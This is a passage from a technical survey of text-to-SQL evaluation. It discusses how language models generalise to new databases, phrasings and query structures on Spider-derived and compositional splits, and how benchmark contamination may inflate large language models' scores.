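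The language model T5-Large fully matched only 4.1% of SEDE's test queries, even after training on SEDE. When trained on Spider, it fully matched 61.2% of Spider's development queries. The researchers preferred a score that gives partial credit for each correct element of a clause. By this measure, the model scored 50.6 on SEDE and 86.3 on Spider.

Models can therefore score poorly even on a known database when the requests are vague and the queries varied. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because many different queries can answer a vague request, and a reasonable interpretation that differs from the original author's lowers both scores.

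### Altered versions of Spider

KaggleDBQA differs from Spider in its schemas, wording and queries, so it is hard to trace a drop in accuracy to one cause. Other researchers made controlled changes to Spider's questions or databases. Xiang Deng and colleagues created Spider-Realistic in 2021 by removing or rewording direct mentions of columns. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (2021) introduced Spider-Syn, and Gan and colleagues made Spider-DK (domain knowledge).

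*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the largest set of changes, with 17 test sets containing about 15,000 altered examples, each paired with its original. *Measuring Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing Model on the Question Generalizability* (2023) later introduced Spider-QG.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | Direct mentions of columns in the question | Database and query |
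| Spider-Syn | Words that match the schema, replaced by synonyms | Database and query |
| Spider-DK | Domain knowledge needed for the question, sometimes with an added condition in the query | Database |
| Dr.Spider, 3 database sets | Column names or the form of the stored data, with the query adjusted to fit | Question |
| Dr.Spider, 9 question sets | Wording of the question | Database and query |
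| Dr.Spider, 5 SQL sets | One value, number, comparison or sort order, in both question and query | Database and the rest of the question |
| Spider-QG | Values, synonyms for values, or wording produced by back-translation | Database and the structure of the query |

The exact match of a RAT-SQL model fell from 69.7% on the original questions to 48.2% on Spider-Syn. Training on questions with synonyms raised the Spider-Syn score to 59.9%, but lowered the score on the original questions by about two points. The drop on Spider-Syn was thus partly due to a lack of such questions in the training data.

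Gan and colleagues designed Spider-DK to avoid the objection they had raised against GeoQuery. Its questions mostly require knowledge that also occurs in Spider's training set. For example, the system must infer that "abandoned dogs" are those with a 1 in the column `abandoned_y`. Gan and colleagues changed 265 of the 535 questions. The best system scored 67.8% on the original versions and 44.1% on Spider-DK, and 27.1% on the questions that required domain knowledge. The same system scored 98.4% on 125 training questions involving such knowledge. It had evidently fitted those examples without learning to apply the knowledge elsewhere, and this cannot be explained by conventions that the system could not have guessed.

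### What Dr.Spider's separate test sets revealed

In Dr.Spider, each database or question set includes only questions that the change affects, and researchers can compare accuracy on the same questions before and after it. The table shows average execution accuracy for T5-3B with PICARD, the most robust of the systems that Chang and colleagues trained on Spider.

| Type of change | Before (%) | After (%) |
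|---|---|---|
| Database | 78.9 | 55.0 |
| Question | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| SQL | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| All 17 sets | 76.6 | 65.9 |

The largest fall, from 88.7% to 43.7%, occurred when the database stored the same information in another form, such as a year of birth instead of an age. Rewording the question without changing its key terms made little difference (79.6% before and 78.3% after). Replacing a value with a synonym caused a much larger fall, from 72.5% to 53.0%. The system therefore depended heavily on matching the question's words to the database, as the column-mention rates suggest.

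Changing a number usually did little harm, but there were exceptions. For example, the system correctly handled a question about the "3 youngest winners". When the 3 became an 8, it looked for winners whose age was 8.

Models can also fail on simple questions. In *Testing Cross-Database Semantic Parsers Using Canonical Utterances*, Lent, Yavuz and colleagues (2021) used a grammar to generate plain questions about single tables in Spider's databases, each testing one SQL element. Four systems that scored 68% to 73% on Spider's development set averaged between 43% and 56% on these questions. All four failed on every question that required five or six columns in the result. The generated wording is sometimes stilted, but reviewers judged that 39 of 40 sampled questions meant the same as their queries.

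If Spider's explicit wording is a cause of poor transfer, more natural training questions should help. In *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite Spider's training questions more naturally. For example, "What are the names of body builders whose total score is higher than 300?" became "Who are the body builders with a score over 300?" Adding the rewritten questions roughly doubled the training set, while the databases and queries stayed the same. They report better results on Dr.Spider's question sets, GeoQuery and KaggleDBQA, which supports the view that wording caused some of the earlier failures.

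### UNITE and training on more datasets

Another possible remedy is to add varied training data, which Lan and colleagues tested with their UNITE collection. They trained three systems first on Spider alone and then on the combined training sets of seven datasets. They tested each version on those seven and on eleven others that supplied no training data. The table gives average execution accuracy, with the averages for the seven datasets calculated from the individual scores.

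| System | Seven datasets, Spider training (%) | Seven datasets, UNITE training (%) | Eleven others, Spider training (%) | Eleven others, UNITE training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASAT | 38.1 | 69.0 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| T5-3B | 33.6 | 62.1 | 31.5 | 33.2 |
| T5-3B + PICARD | 39.1 | 61.9 | 37.3 | 39.0 |

The training set was 13 times larger than Spider's. Training on it raised scores by 23 to 31 points on the seven datasets, even though their test databases were new, but by only about two points on the others. The systems seem to have learned much about how each dataset phrases its questions and queries, and this knowledge did not transfer to the other datasets. Individual results varied widely. With the larger training set, T5-3B with PICARD rose from 48.1% to 68.2% on GeoQuery but fell from 28.0% to 7.5% on IMDB.

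Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, had the highest average on the eleven datasets, 42.9%, with three examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning for text-to-SQL. The results also include four of the filtered sets from 2020. The best scores by any system on GeoQuery and IMDB were 68.2% and 41.1%, up from Suhr and colleagues' 41.6% and 24.6%. The best scores on Advising and ATIS were still only 11.7% and 3.1%.

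Unfamiliar query structures may be part of the reason, since only 2.4% of the SQL patterns in the filtered ATIS set also occur in Spider. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the best score on KaggleDBQA was 40.4% even though half of its patterns occur in Spider.

### Cross-benchmark results in 2026

More recent work has had some success with synthetic training data. In *EVOLSQL*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate about 129,000 new question-query pairs for the databases in BIRD, which are larger and less tidy than Spider's. The process starts from BIRD's training questions and makes the queries progressively more complex, for instance by adding a join or a nested query. It then runs each query and corrects errors. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 86.1% on Spider's test set.

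Pan and colleagues present the model's 86.1% score as evidence of generalisation because they derived the synthetic pairs from BIRD and used no Spider databases to create them. However, the model was also trained on the original BIRD and Spider training sets. It scored 82.8% without the synthetic pairs, so they added about three points. The base model scored 82.2% with no fine-tuning.

Their results on other benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, especially those on EHRSQL, which has questions about hospital records, and ScienceBenchmark, which covers scientific databases. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

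| Fine-tuning data | Spider-DK | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic | EHRSQL | ScienceBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 24.3 | 45.2 |
| BIRD and Spider | 65.8 | 65.9 | 71.9 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| BIRD, Spider and synthetic pairs | 74.2 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 38.6 | 51.8 |

Fine-tuning on BIRD and Spider alone slightly lowered accuracy on Spider-DK and ScienceBenchmark. The synthetic pairs raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, so training on more varied queries for one set of databases did help with others. The model was still 34 points less accurate on ScienceBenchmark than on Spider's test set, and 47 points less accurate on EHRSQL. As with the older datasets, these gaps may combine real failures to generalise with conventions the model could not have known, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributes.

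## Splits that hold out combinations of query parts, 2020 to 2026

When a system fails on databases from another source, the cause may be the schema, the wording, an unstated convention or the structure of the query. To study structure on its own, researchers have used the same databases in training and testing and held out combinations of query parts. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) did this with questions from Spider in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*. T5-Base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, got 82.0% of the test questions right on a random split, but 60.9% when the test questions combined familiar parts in new ways. The gap varied widely in later tests, partly because researchers disagree about what makes a query new.

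### Two weaknesses of the query split

The query split guarantees that no test template occurs in training, but two templates can be almost the same. On the university database, these differ only in the column they return:

```sql
SELECT title FROM course WHERE course_id = [number]
SELECT professor_id FROM course WHERE course_id = [number]
```

If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a system only has to exchange one column name.

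A query split does not ensure that every part of a test query appears in training, so a model may answer wrongly because a column is unfamiliar rather than because it recombines known parts poorly.

### Atoms and compounds

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, devised a method for testing models on new combinations of familiar elements. They call the basic elements of an example atoms and their combinations compounds. They argue that a good test keeps the atoms about as frequent as in training while making the compounds as different as possible.

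Shaw and colleagues applied this to SQL by treating each token (a keyword, name or symbol) as an atom. A program works out the grammatical structure of each query as a tree, and elements one or two steps apart in the tree form compounds. Suppose the training set contains these two queries:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT title) FROM course
SELECT department FROM professor
```

A test question then asks how many different departments there are:

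```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT department) FROM professor
```

Every token of the test query occurs in training, but the compound that applies the count to `department` does not.

Keysers and colleagues had worked with questions generated by a program, so their atoms were the program's rules. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), pairs 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, with queries in SPARQL, a language for facts stored as a network. They used it to test how well older kinds of split hold out combinations. In one split, the training and test sets shared no query patterns, even after the names of entities and properties were removed. Yet the split's compound divergence, which measures how much the combinations in the two sets differ on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.008. A test set can therefore contain only new patterns and still consist almost entirely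 of familiar combinations.

The paper's own splits reached a divergence of about 0.7. Three neural networks averaged between 15% and 19% accuracy on these splits, compared with more than 97% on a random split.

### How compound divergence works

Shaw and colleagues use the same formula. Let *p*ₖ be the frequency of compound *k* in the training set, as a share of all compounds there, and *q*ₖ its frequency in the test set. The divergence is

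*D* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^0.1 · *q*ₖ^0.9.

If the two sets have identical frequencies, the sum is 1 and *D* is 0. If they have no compound in common, every product contains a zero, so the sum is 0 and *D* is 1.

Now suppose there are only two compounds, with frequencies *p* = (0.9, 0.1) in training and *q* = (0.1, 0.9) in the test. Then

*D* = 1 − (0.9^0.1 · 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 · 0.9^0.9) ≈ 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15.

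This is low given that the frequencies are reversed. The small exponent on *p* brings any frequency above zero much closer to 1. For example, 0.1^0.1 is about 0.79 and 0.01^0.1 is about 0.63, but zero stays zero. The table shows how *D* changes as the second compound, which makes up 90% of the test set, becomes rarer in training. The last column shows the result with both exponents set to 0.5.

| Share of the second compound in training | *D* with exponents 0.1 and 0.9 | *D* with both exponents 0.5 |
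|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With the small exponent, most of the increase in divergence comes when the compound disappears from training. Keysers and colleagues chose it because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than whether its frequencies in training and test match. They used 0.5 for atoms, because they wanted those frequencies to match.

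The formula also limits how many test compounds can be new. If a share *u* of them never occurs in training, the divergence *D* must be at least 1 − (1 − *u*)^0.9. At most 74% of test compounds can therefore be new when *D* is 0.7, and at most 20% when it is 0.18.

### Building a split by swapping examples

Shaw and colleagues start from a random split. Their program first swaps examples between the training and test sets until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then swaps one pair of examples at a time, one from each set, if the swap raises the divergence without breaking this rule, and stops when it can't find another such pair. The resulting divergence is high but not necessarily the highest possible.

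Shaw and colleagues' rule about atoms is weaker than the one for CFQ. They require only that each atom in the test set appear in at least one training example, whereas Keysers and colleagues kept the frequencies of atoms nearly equal in the training and test sets, with a divergence of at most 0.02.

For Spider, the researchers took questions on the 51 training databases with more than 50 examples each and divided them into 3,282 for training and 1,094 for testing. They also made three other splits of about the same size: a random split, a template split (their name for a query split) and a length split, which puts the longest questions in the test set. In all four splits, the training and test sets cover the same databases. The researchers made similar splits of GeoQuery, with about 440 questions in each part, and also tested the standard split.

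### Results on Spider and GeoQuery

The table gives exact match for T5-Base and for T5-3B, a version with 3 billion parameters. On Spider, the score ignores values.

| Split | Test questions with an unseen atom (%) | Compound divergence | T5-Base (%) | T5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, random | 6.2 | 0.03 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Spider, template | 30.3 | 0.08 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Spider, length | 27.4 | 0.08 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
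| Spider, divergence | 0 | 0.18 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 0.3 | 0.03 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 0.9 | 0.07 | 87.0 | 83.1 |
| GeoQuery, length | 4.3 | 0.17 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| GeoQuery, divergence | 0 | 0.19 | 54.3 | 51.6 |

On Spider, the template split and the divergence split were about equally hard for T5-Base. On GeoQuery, the model's score fell by only 6 points on the template split but by 39 on the divergence split. A researcher who had tested only the template split on GeoQuery would have concluded that the model recombined query parts well.

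The 87.0% is not comparable with the 20% that the copying model scored on GeoQuery's query split in 2018, because Shaw and colleagues used a stronger model, replaced names with placeholders and used FunQL instead of SQL. FunQL is a notation of nested functions, in which the longest river is `longest(river)`. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had already found that a query split matters less for logical forms that closely follow the question's wording.

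The same difference between notations caused a method designed for recombination to fail on SQL. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that derives grammar rules from the training examples, such as a rule that turns "the largest X" into `largest(X)`. It scored 100% on SCAN, an artificial dataset of commands such as "jump twice". On GeoQuery's divergence split, it produced answers for only 43.7% of the questions, but 94.1% of those answers were correct. On Spider's divergence split, it produced answers for only 0.6%. One phrase of a question can affect several separate clauses of a SQL query, and the rules could not express this.

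### Why divergence does not fully predict difficulty

On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in a network's accuracy across splits, while the relative lengths of training and test examples explained 11% to 22%. The relationship between compound divergence and accuracy is weaker for questions written by people. Spider's template and length splits have the same divergence, but T5-Base scored ten points lower on the length split. On GeoQuery, the length split had slightly lower divergence than the divergence split but was still harder. T5 rarely produced outputs longer than the longest one in its training data, so it failed on long queries for a reason that compound divergence does not measure.

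The divergences for Spider and GeoQuery are also far below those for CFQ. At most about a fifth of the compounds in either divergence split can be absent from training. Keysers and colleagues designed CFQ to have few atoms and very many compounds, which makes it easier to separate the training and test sets. The Spider results therefore don't show how a model would do if most compounds were new.

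Two splits with the same divergence can also differ in difficulty, because different combinations may be missing from training. The three networks scored 29% to 37% on the first CFQ split but averaged below 20% over all three splits, although the divergences were almost equal. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) includes a separately built divergence split of Spider, on which T5-Base scored 66.2%, about five points more than on the original one. Small score differences between papers that built their own splits are therefore weak evidence about which system recombines query parts better.

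### How much unseen and rare parts contribute

The template split does not require every atom in the test queries to appear in training, so unseen tokens could account for part of its difficulty. On Spider, 30.3% of test questions need a token that appears in no training query. T5-Base scored 53.9% on these questions and 61.6% on the rest.

Accuracy falls 23 points from 82.0% on the random split to the template split, and leaving out the questions with unseen atoms recovers only about 2 of those points. Most of the fall must therefore come from new combinations or other differences between the two test sets. The model received the schema with each question and could copy column names from it, so unseen names might have mattered more without the schema. Accuracy on the template split without the schema was 45.3%.

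The schema helped even more on the divergence split, where it raised accuracy from 42.3% to 60.9%, although every name in the test queries had occurred in training. On the random split it added only 5.5 points. One likely reason is that some names were rare, since the divergence split only requires each name to appear in training at least once. Shaw and colleagues found direct evidence of this on GeoQuery's divergence split, where 53% of T5-Base's errors were on questions whose correct query contains an atom found in only one training example. The split is meant to isolate recombination, but it also tests how well a model learns an atom from one example.

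Other errors look like failures to recombine. In 52 of the 201 wrong answers on this split, the model first went wrong at a point where the correct symbol and the two before it formed a sequence that never occurs in training. One question was "how many states are next to major rivers". In the training data, `major` was often followed by the operation `intersection` but never directly by `river`. T5-Base inserted an unnecessary `intersection` and a placeholder for a name that was not in the question.

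*T5QL* (2022) describes a version of T5-Base that predicts a query's tables before its columns. The paper reports that this change raised exact match on Spider's divergence split by 22 points, a relative gain of 52%. These figures imply a baseline of about 42%, which matches T5-Base without the schema. T5-Base with the schema scores 60.9%, so the improvement over it would be only about three points.

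### Spider-CG and new combinations of phrases

A split of an existing dataset can only hold out combinations that the dataset already contains. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2022) created new combinations in *Measuring and Improving Compositional Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Component Alignment*. They divided Spider's questions into phrases and had two annotators match each phrase with its part of the query. A program then recombined the phrases to make Spider-CG, a set of 45,599 examples.

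About half of these examples replace one phrase with another from the same database, and the rest add a phrase. For example, "List the writers who have written more than one book" can gain the condition "and who have published a book with price more than 40". The program adds only conditions and sort orders, and it checks that the added phrase describes the same noun as the phrase before it. A reviewer found 99% of 2,000 sampled examples acceptable, though some are odd, such as a request for the name of employees named Mark Young.

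After training on a question containing "students who is the oldest", a system tested on a divergence split may have to recognise that "the oldest student" corresponds to the same query. Spider-CG doesn't require recognising such paraphrases, because it tests whether a system can use a phrase it knows in a new sentence.

Replacing phrases made little difference. RAT-SQL with the pretrained model GAP scored 72.7% on Spider's development set and 70.3% on replaced phrases in the same unseen databases, which suggests that the artificial sentences were not a problem in themselves. The results for added phrases, again by exact match, were much lower:

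| RAT-SQL version | Spider development set (%) | Added phrases, training databases (%) | Added phrases, unseen databases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes SQL | 72.7 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| Writes NatSQL | 73.9 | 67.8 | 60.5 |
| Writes NatSQL, trained phrase by phrase | 74.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |

NatSQL is a simplified notation that a program converts into SQL. Switching to it recovered more than half of the loss, so the fall from 72.7% to about 45% greatly overstates how hard it is to combine phrases. Part of the fall comes from the scoring method. Gan and colleagues generated the reference queries from NatSQL, and when they did the same for Spider's training questions, about 9% of the queries no longer matched the originals. A system that had learned Spider's own way of writing SQL could therefore lose points for correct queries.

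The drop is smaller when measured by execution accuracy. The version that writes NatSQL without phrase-by-phrase training scored 75.8% on Spider's development set, 70.4% on examples with added phrases from training databases and 68.9% on those from unseen databases. The examples with added phrases are generally harder, with 39% of those from training databases in Spider's most difficult category, compared with 16% of the original development questions. Much of the remaining drop may therefore be due to longer queries rather than new combinations.

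### Competing definitions of a template

Papers that report results on "new templates" often define a template differently. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues masked only the values in a query, and Shaw and colleagues likewise masked numbers and quoted text in Spider. Somov and Tutubalina (2023), in *Shifted PAUQ*, also masked table and column names, so their templates correspond to SQL patterns. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) removes the same elements from each query's syntax tree, but uses the results to compare the structures in different datasets.

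The choice between templates and patterns affects which queries count as new. The two university queries about a course number have different templates but the same SQL pattern, so a split by pattern keeps them together. Splitting by pattern ignores trivial differences in column names, but it makes some groups very large. In the 20,489 queries that Li and colleagues studied in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, 7 patterns covered 10% of the queries and about 40 covered 30%. If a researcher assigns whole patterns to the training and test sets at random, the test set can change greatly depending on where a few common patterns are placed.

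Masking more of a query does not necessarily lower scores. Somov and Tutubalina also built a split by SQL pattern for *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, and T5-3B reached 73.8% execution accuracy on it. The same model scored 64.8% on exact match on the template split of Shaw and colleagues, where a test query could share its pattern with a training query. These scores do not show which split is harder, because the measures differ and the newer split uses PAUQ, a corrected and extended version of Spider.

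### Training on short queries and testing on long ones

Somov and Tutubalina (2023) sorted PAUQ's queries by the length of their SQL patterns, measured after masking. One split puts the shorter patterns in the training set and the longer ones in the test set, and another does the reverse. They removed test queries that contained tokens absent from the training patterns. Masked pattern length has an advantage over question length, because a question may be long only because it contains long names.

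In the split that trains on short patterns and tests on long ones, patterns averaged 15 tokens in the training set and 42 in the test set. RESDSQL, a system that generates a query's structure before the full query, had an execution accuracy of 30% on this split, even though it had trained on the same databases. It scored 74% on PAUQ's original split, where the test databases are new, and 80% when trained on long queries and tested on short ones. Both length splits test only new patterns, so new patterns alone do not explain the 30% score.

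Somov and Tutubalina divided each query into compounds, such as a condition or a join, and estimated what share of the expected compounds the predictions contained. On the long queries, RESDSQL's predictions contained 68% of the expected compounds, and 42% of those absent from training. These figures are approximate because the paper's example of the measure does not fit its definition, but they suggest that a long query often fails because of a few wrong parts.

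A wrong query matters less if the system can detect that it is probably wrong and decline to answer. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* trained a classifier to reject queries based on the model's uncertainty. For T5-3B on long queries, the classifier rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also most of the correct ones, so the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28.2% to 11.2%. On EHRSQL, where the test questions use familiar templates, the same method lowered this share only from 71.2% to 62.6%.

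### New phrasings and new SQL constructs

In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, to answer questions about a database. The database records which objects led an image classifier to its decisions, such as a bed in a picture of a bedroom. They trained the model on 50,000 examples generated from only 24 query templates, and it returned the right result for 95.2% of new questions from the same templates.

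Accuracy was 45.1% on 182 questions that expressed these query types in unfamiliar ways. The model correctly answered 90% of nested questions, but only 12% of informal ones, such as those beginning "yo how many", and none of the questions with a double negation. Its training questions came from a fixed stock of phrases and synonyms, which apparently did not prepare it for how people might really write.

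For 118 questions that needed SQL constructs absent from the training templates, accuracy was 19.5%. This average hides an almost complete division between types of question:

| Construct | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Several filters in sequence | 12 | 12 |
| Search for part of a word | 8 | 8 |
| Objects that never appear in a class | 10 | 2 |
| One object or the other, but not both | 9 | 1 |
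| Six other constructs | 79 | 0 |

Vasu and Mangannavar attribute the two perfect scores to the model rearranging familiar fragments. The constructs with no correct answers include window functions, which can rank rows without grouping them, and `CASE` expressions, which choose a value according to a condition. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, the model could form some new compounds but could not supply new atoms. This division is not exact, because the model also failed all 11 questions with complex conditions on groups, even though some training templates have simpler conditions of this kind.

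Nearly all the wrong queries still ran, because the model usually fell back on the closest template it was trained on. Vasu and Mangannavar describe this as graceful degradation. For a user, a wrong query that runs could be worse than an error message, since it returns a plausible answer to a different question. The exact percentages depend on the paper's mix of question types, and they come from one schema and 24 templates. They are good evidence about the risks of narrow fine-tuning, but not about how often a system with broader training would fail.

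### Whether larger models close the gap

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested models from 60 million to 540 billion parameters on several datasets, including GeoQuery's template, length and divergence splits. Increasing the size of fine-tuned models generally left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, except on CFQ. Larger fine-tuned models were also more likely to repeat an output from the training data. When models were given only a few examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, accuracy rose with size, but even the largest model usually did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned one.

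A larger model can do worse than a smaller one. For "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", from a dataset of calendar requests, the smallest T5 model correctly combined a new event with a search for the user's team. The version with 11 billion parameters titled the event "Team Meeting" and invited nobody.

Results for SQL are mixed on whether larger models generalise better. On Spider's divergence split, accuracy was 21 points lower than on the random split for T5-Base and 16 points lower for the larger T5-3B. But in *EHR-SeqSQL* (2024), which uses questions about hospital records, T5-3B did worse than T5-Base on test queries with new structures made of familiar parts. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT generalised better than the fine-tuned models on this benchmark when each question required a single complete query. In GLARE's tests of new phrasings and constructs, Gemma 2 scored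 30.3%, 35.0% and 34.3% with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 scored 40.0% with both 7 and 14 billion.

The largest improvement came from a model that researchers had not fine-tuned for the task. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* gives execution accuracy on three splits of PAUQ:

| System | New databases (%) | New SQL patterns (%) | Longer queries (%) |
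|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63.4 | 69.0 | 24.3 |
| T5-3B | 70.9 | 73.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 69.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 76.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

GPT-4 was only slightly better than Llama on new databases, but 16 points better on new patterns and 30 points better on longer queries. It still scored about 20 points lower on longer queries than on new patterns in general. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4 was not narrowed by fine-tuning and was given the five most similar training questions, with their queries, for each test question. The test questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since most of PAUQ comes from Spider, which had been public for years before GPT-4's release. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

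## Large language models that may have seen the test data, 2022 to 2026

A database split guarantees that test databases are new to a system only if researchers know what the system was trained on, and with large language models they usually don't. In pretraining, developers train these models on vast amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's databases, queries and questions. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 could restore 33% of the hidden column names in Spider's development databases, but only 13% in similar databases that the researchers had made. This is good evidence that the model had seen some of Spider's schemas. How much such exposure raises benchmark scores is much less certain, because new databases may be harder for other reasons and many reference queries are wrong.

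### What a model may have seen

Developers can accidentally include published benchmarks in a model's training data. Sun and colleagues point out that Spider and the older single-domain datasets are all on GitHub, and that Spider is also on Hugging Face. Text-to-SQL data may also be in the data developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The public copies of the older datasets contain both the training and the test questions, so a query split no longer keeps the test queries unseen once a model has trained on such a copy.

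The effect depends on what the pretraining text contained. If it included the table definitions of the university database, the model might already have learned that `professor_id` in the `course` table records who teaches each course. A database split would then no longer test whether the model can infer this from an unfamiliar schema, but the model would still have to write each query.

If the text also included the reference queries without their questions, the model could have learned which joins and conditions the test requires, and a query split would also no longer guarantee that the test queries were new to the model. If the text included question-query pairs, the model could repeat the query it had seen with each question, and even a question split would not guarantee unseen questions.

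A model may memorise almost nothing from a file that appears only once in its training data. Developers of commercial models also disclose little about what they train on, so researchers mostly have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers.

Ranaldi and colleagues note that benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD take data from public sources, including Wikipedia and Kaggle. A model may therefore have been trained on data from the databases in a hidden test set, even if the questions about them have never been public.

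### Termite and the hidden column names

Ranaldi and colleagues created Termite, a dataset of 202 questions on 10 databases, to test GPT-3.5 on material that could not have been in its training data. They wrote the databases by hand without using public sources. They also encrypted the files and published the password with them, so that people can use the dataset but search engines can't read it.

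To test whether GPT-3.5 had seen the schemas, the researchers removed the sample rows from each database's definition, hid 25% of the column names in each table and asked the model to fill them in. A model can guess some names from the table's name and its other columns, so the results on Termite show roughly how many names it can guess this way.

GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name in two of Spider's 20 development databases, while its best result on a Termite database was 44%. It restored none of the names in some other Spider databases, so it had not memorised them all equally well. If Spider's column names are more predictable, that could explain part of the average difference between the datasets. The researchers matched the two datasets for size and for the shares of abbreviated and compound names, but these measures do not show how easy a name is to guess. Still, guessing is unlikely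 to explain two perfect results.

The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the database definitions and some sample rows, but no example queries, and asked it to write queries. In a second version, they removed the foreign keys and the sample rows. They expected this to reduce accuracy less on Spider, because a model that had memorised a database could fill in the missing foreign keys. The table shows accuracy in per cent, measured on test suites of generated databases.

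| Difficulty of the query | Spider | Termite | Spider, links and rows removed | Termite, links and rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-3.5 did better on Spider at every difficulty level except the hardest, where there was no gap. But scores varied so much between databases that ten are too few for a precise comparison. If the spreads given in the paper are standard deviations across databases, the gaps for easy and hard queries are each slightly more than twice their standard error. The gap for medium queries is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

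Removing the sample rows and the links between tables gives mixed evidence. As the researchers expected, accuracy on hard queries fell by nearly 6 points on Termite and hardly changed on Spider, but accuracy on medium queries fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The largest fall was 12 points, on Termite's easy queries. These use only one table, so losing the sample rows, which show how a database records its values, is a more likely cause than losing the links.

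### Whether Termite was equally hard

A fall in accuracy on new databases is evidence of contamination only if the new databases are otherwise as easy as the old ones. Ranaldi and colleagues compared the difficulty of Spider and Termite by asking ten people who knew SQL to choose the correct query for a question from three options. The average participant was right 91% of the time on Spider and 94% on Termite.

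This makes it unlikely that Termite is much harder for people to understand. But choosing from three queries is easier than writing one, and one of the wrong options was a query for another question. The test could not detect a moderate difference in difficulty because the scores were so close to the maximum. The questions may also differ in how often they name the columns they need, which had a large effect on accuracy in the earlier tests with databases from other sources.

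Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination led researchers to overestimate GPT-3.5's ability. The column test supports their claim that the model knew Spider's schemas, but it does not show that the model had seen question-query pairs. The size of the overestimate is also unclear. They report that small pilot experiments also suggested contamination in GPT-4.

### Reworded questions and newer models

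In *SPENCE* (2026), Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 without making new databases. They reworded questions from the development sets of Spider, BIRD and two conversational benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL. They reasoned that a model that has memorised a test question will do well on close rewordings and worse on distant ones.

GPT-5 used the schema and the reference query to write ten new versions of each question. The researchers ranked the versions by how many changes it takes to turn the original question's grammatical structure into theirs, and removed those whose meaning seemed too different. GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, two open models from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta then answered the original and reworded questions.

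On Spider, every model's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points on the most distant rewordings of the questions. On BIRD, most models did slightly better on close rewordings than on the original questions, and accuracy changed little even on distant ones.

The researchers measured how consistently accuracy declined with Kendall's τ. For *n* ranks,

τ = (*n*c − *n*d) / (½*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n*c is the number of pairs of ranks in which the more distant rewording has the better result, and *n*d the number in which it has the worse result. Ten ranks give 45 pairs. If accuracy falls at every step, τ is −1, and if there is no trend, τ is about 0.

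| Benchmark | Release | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

A τ of −0.89 means that the more distant rewording had the worse result in about 43 of the 45 pairs. For BIRD, it did in about 30 pairs. The coefficient does not measure the size of the decline, since losing a tenth of a point at every step would give −1.

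Safarzadeh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models have memorised more of the older benchmarks. They ruled out some other explanations. Distant rewordings were not noticeably longer, and accuracy still declined among rewordings that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. People judged that more than 85% of sampled Spider rewordings kept the original meaning, with no clear difference between close and distant ones.

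When another language model reworded Spider, accuracy also fell, but only by 6 to 8 points for the three models tested. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on the source of the rewordings as well as on what the models have memorised.

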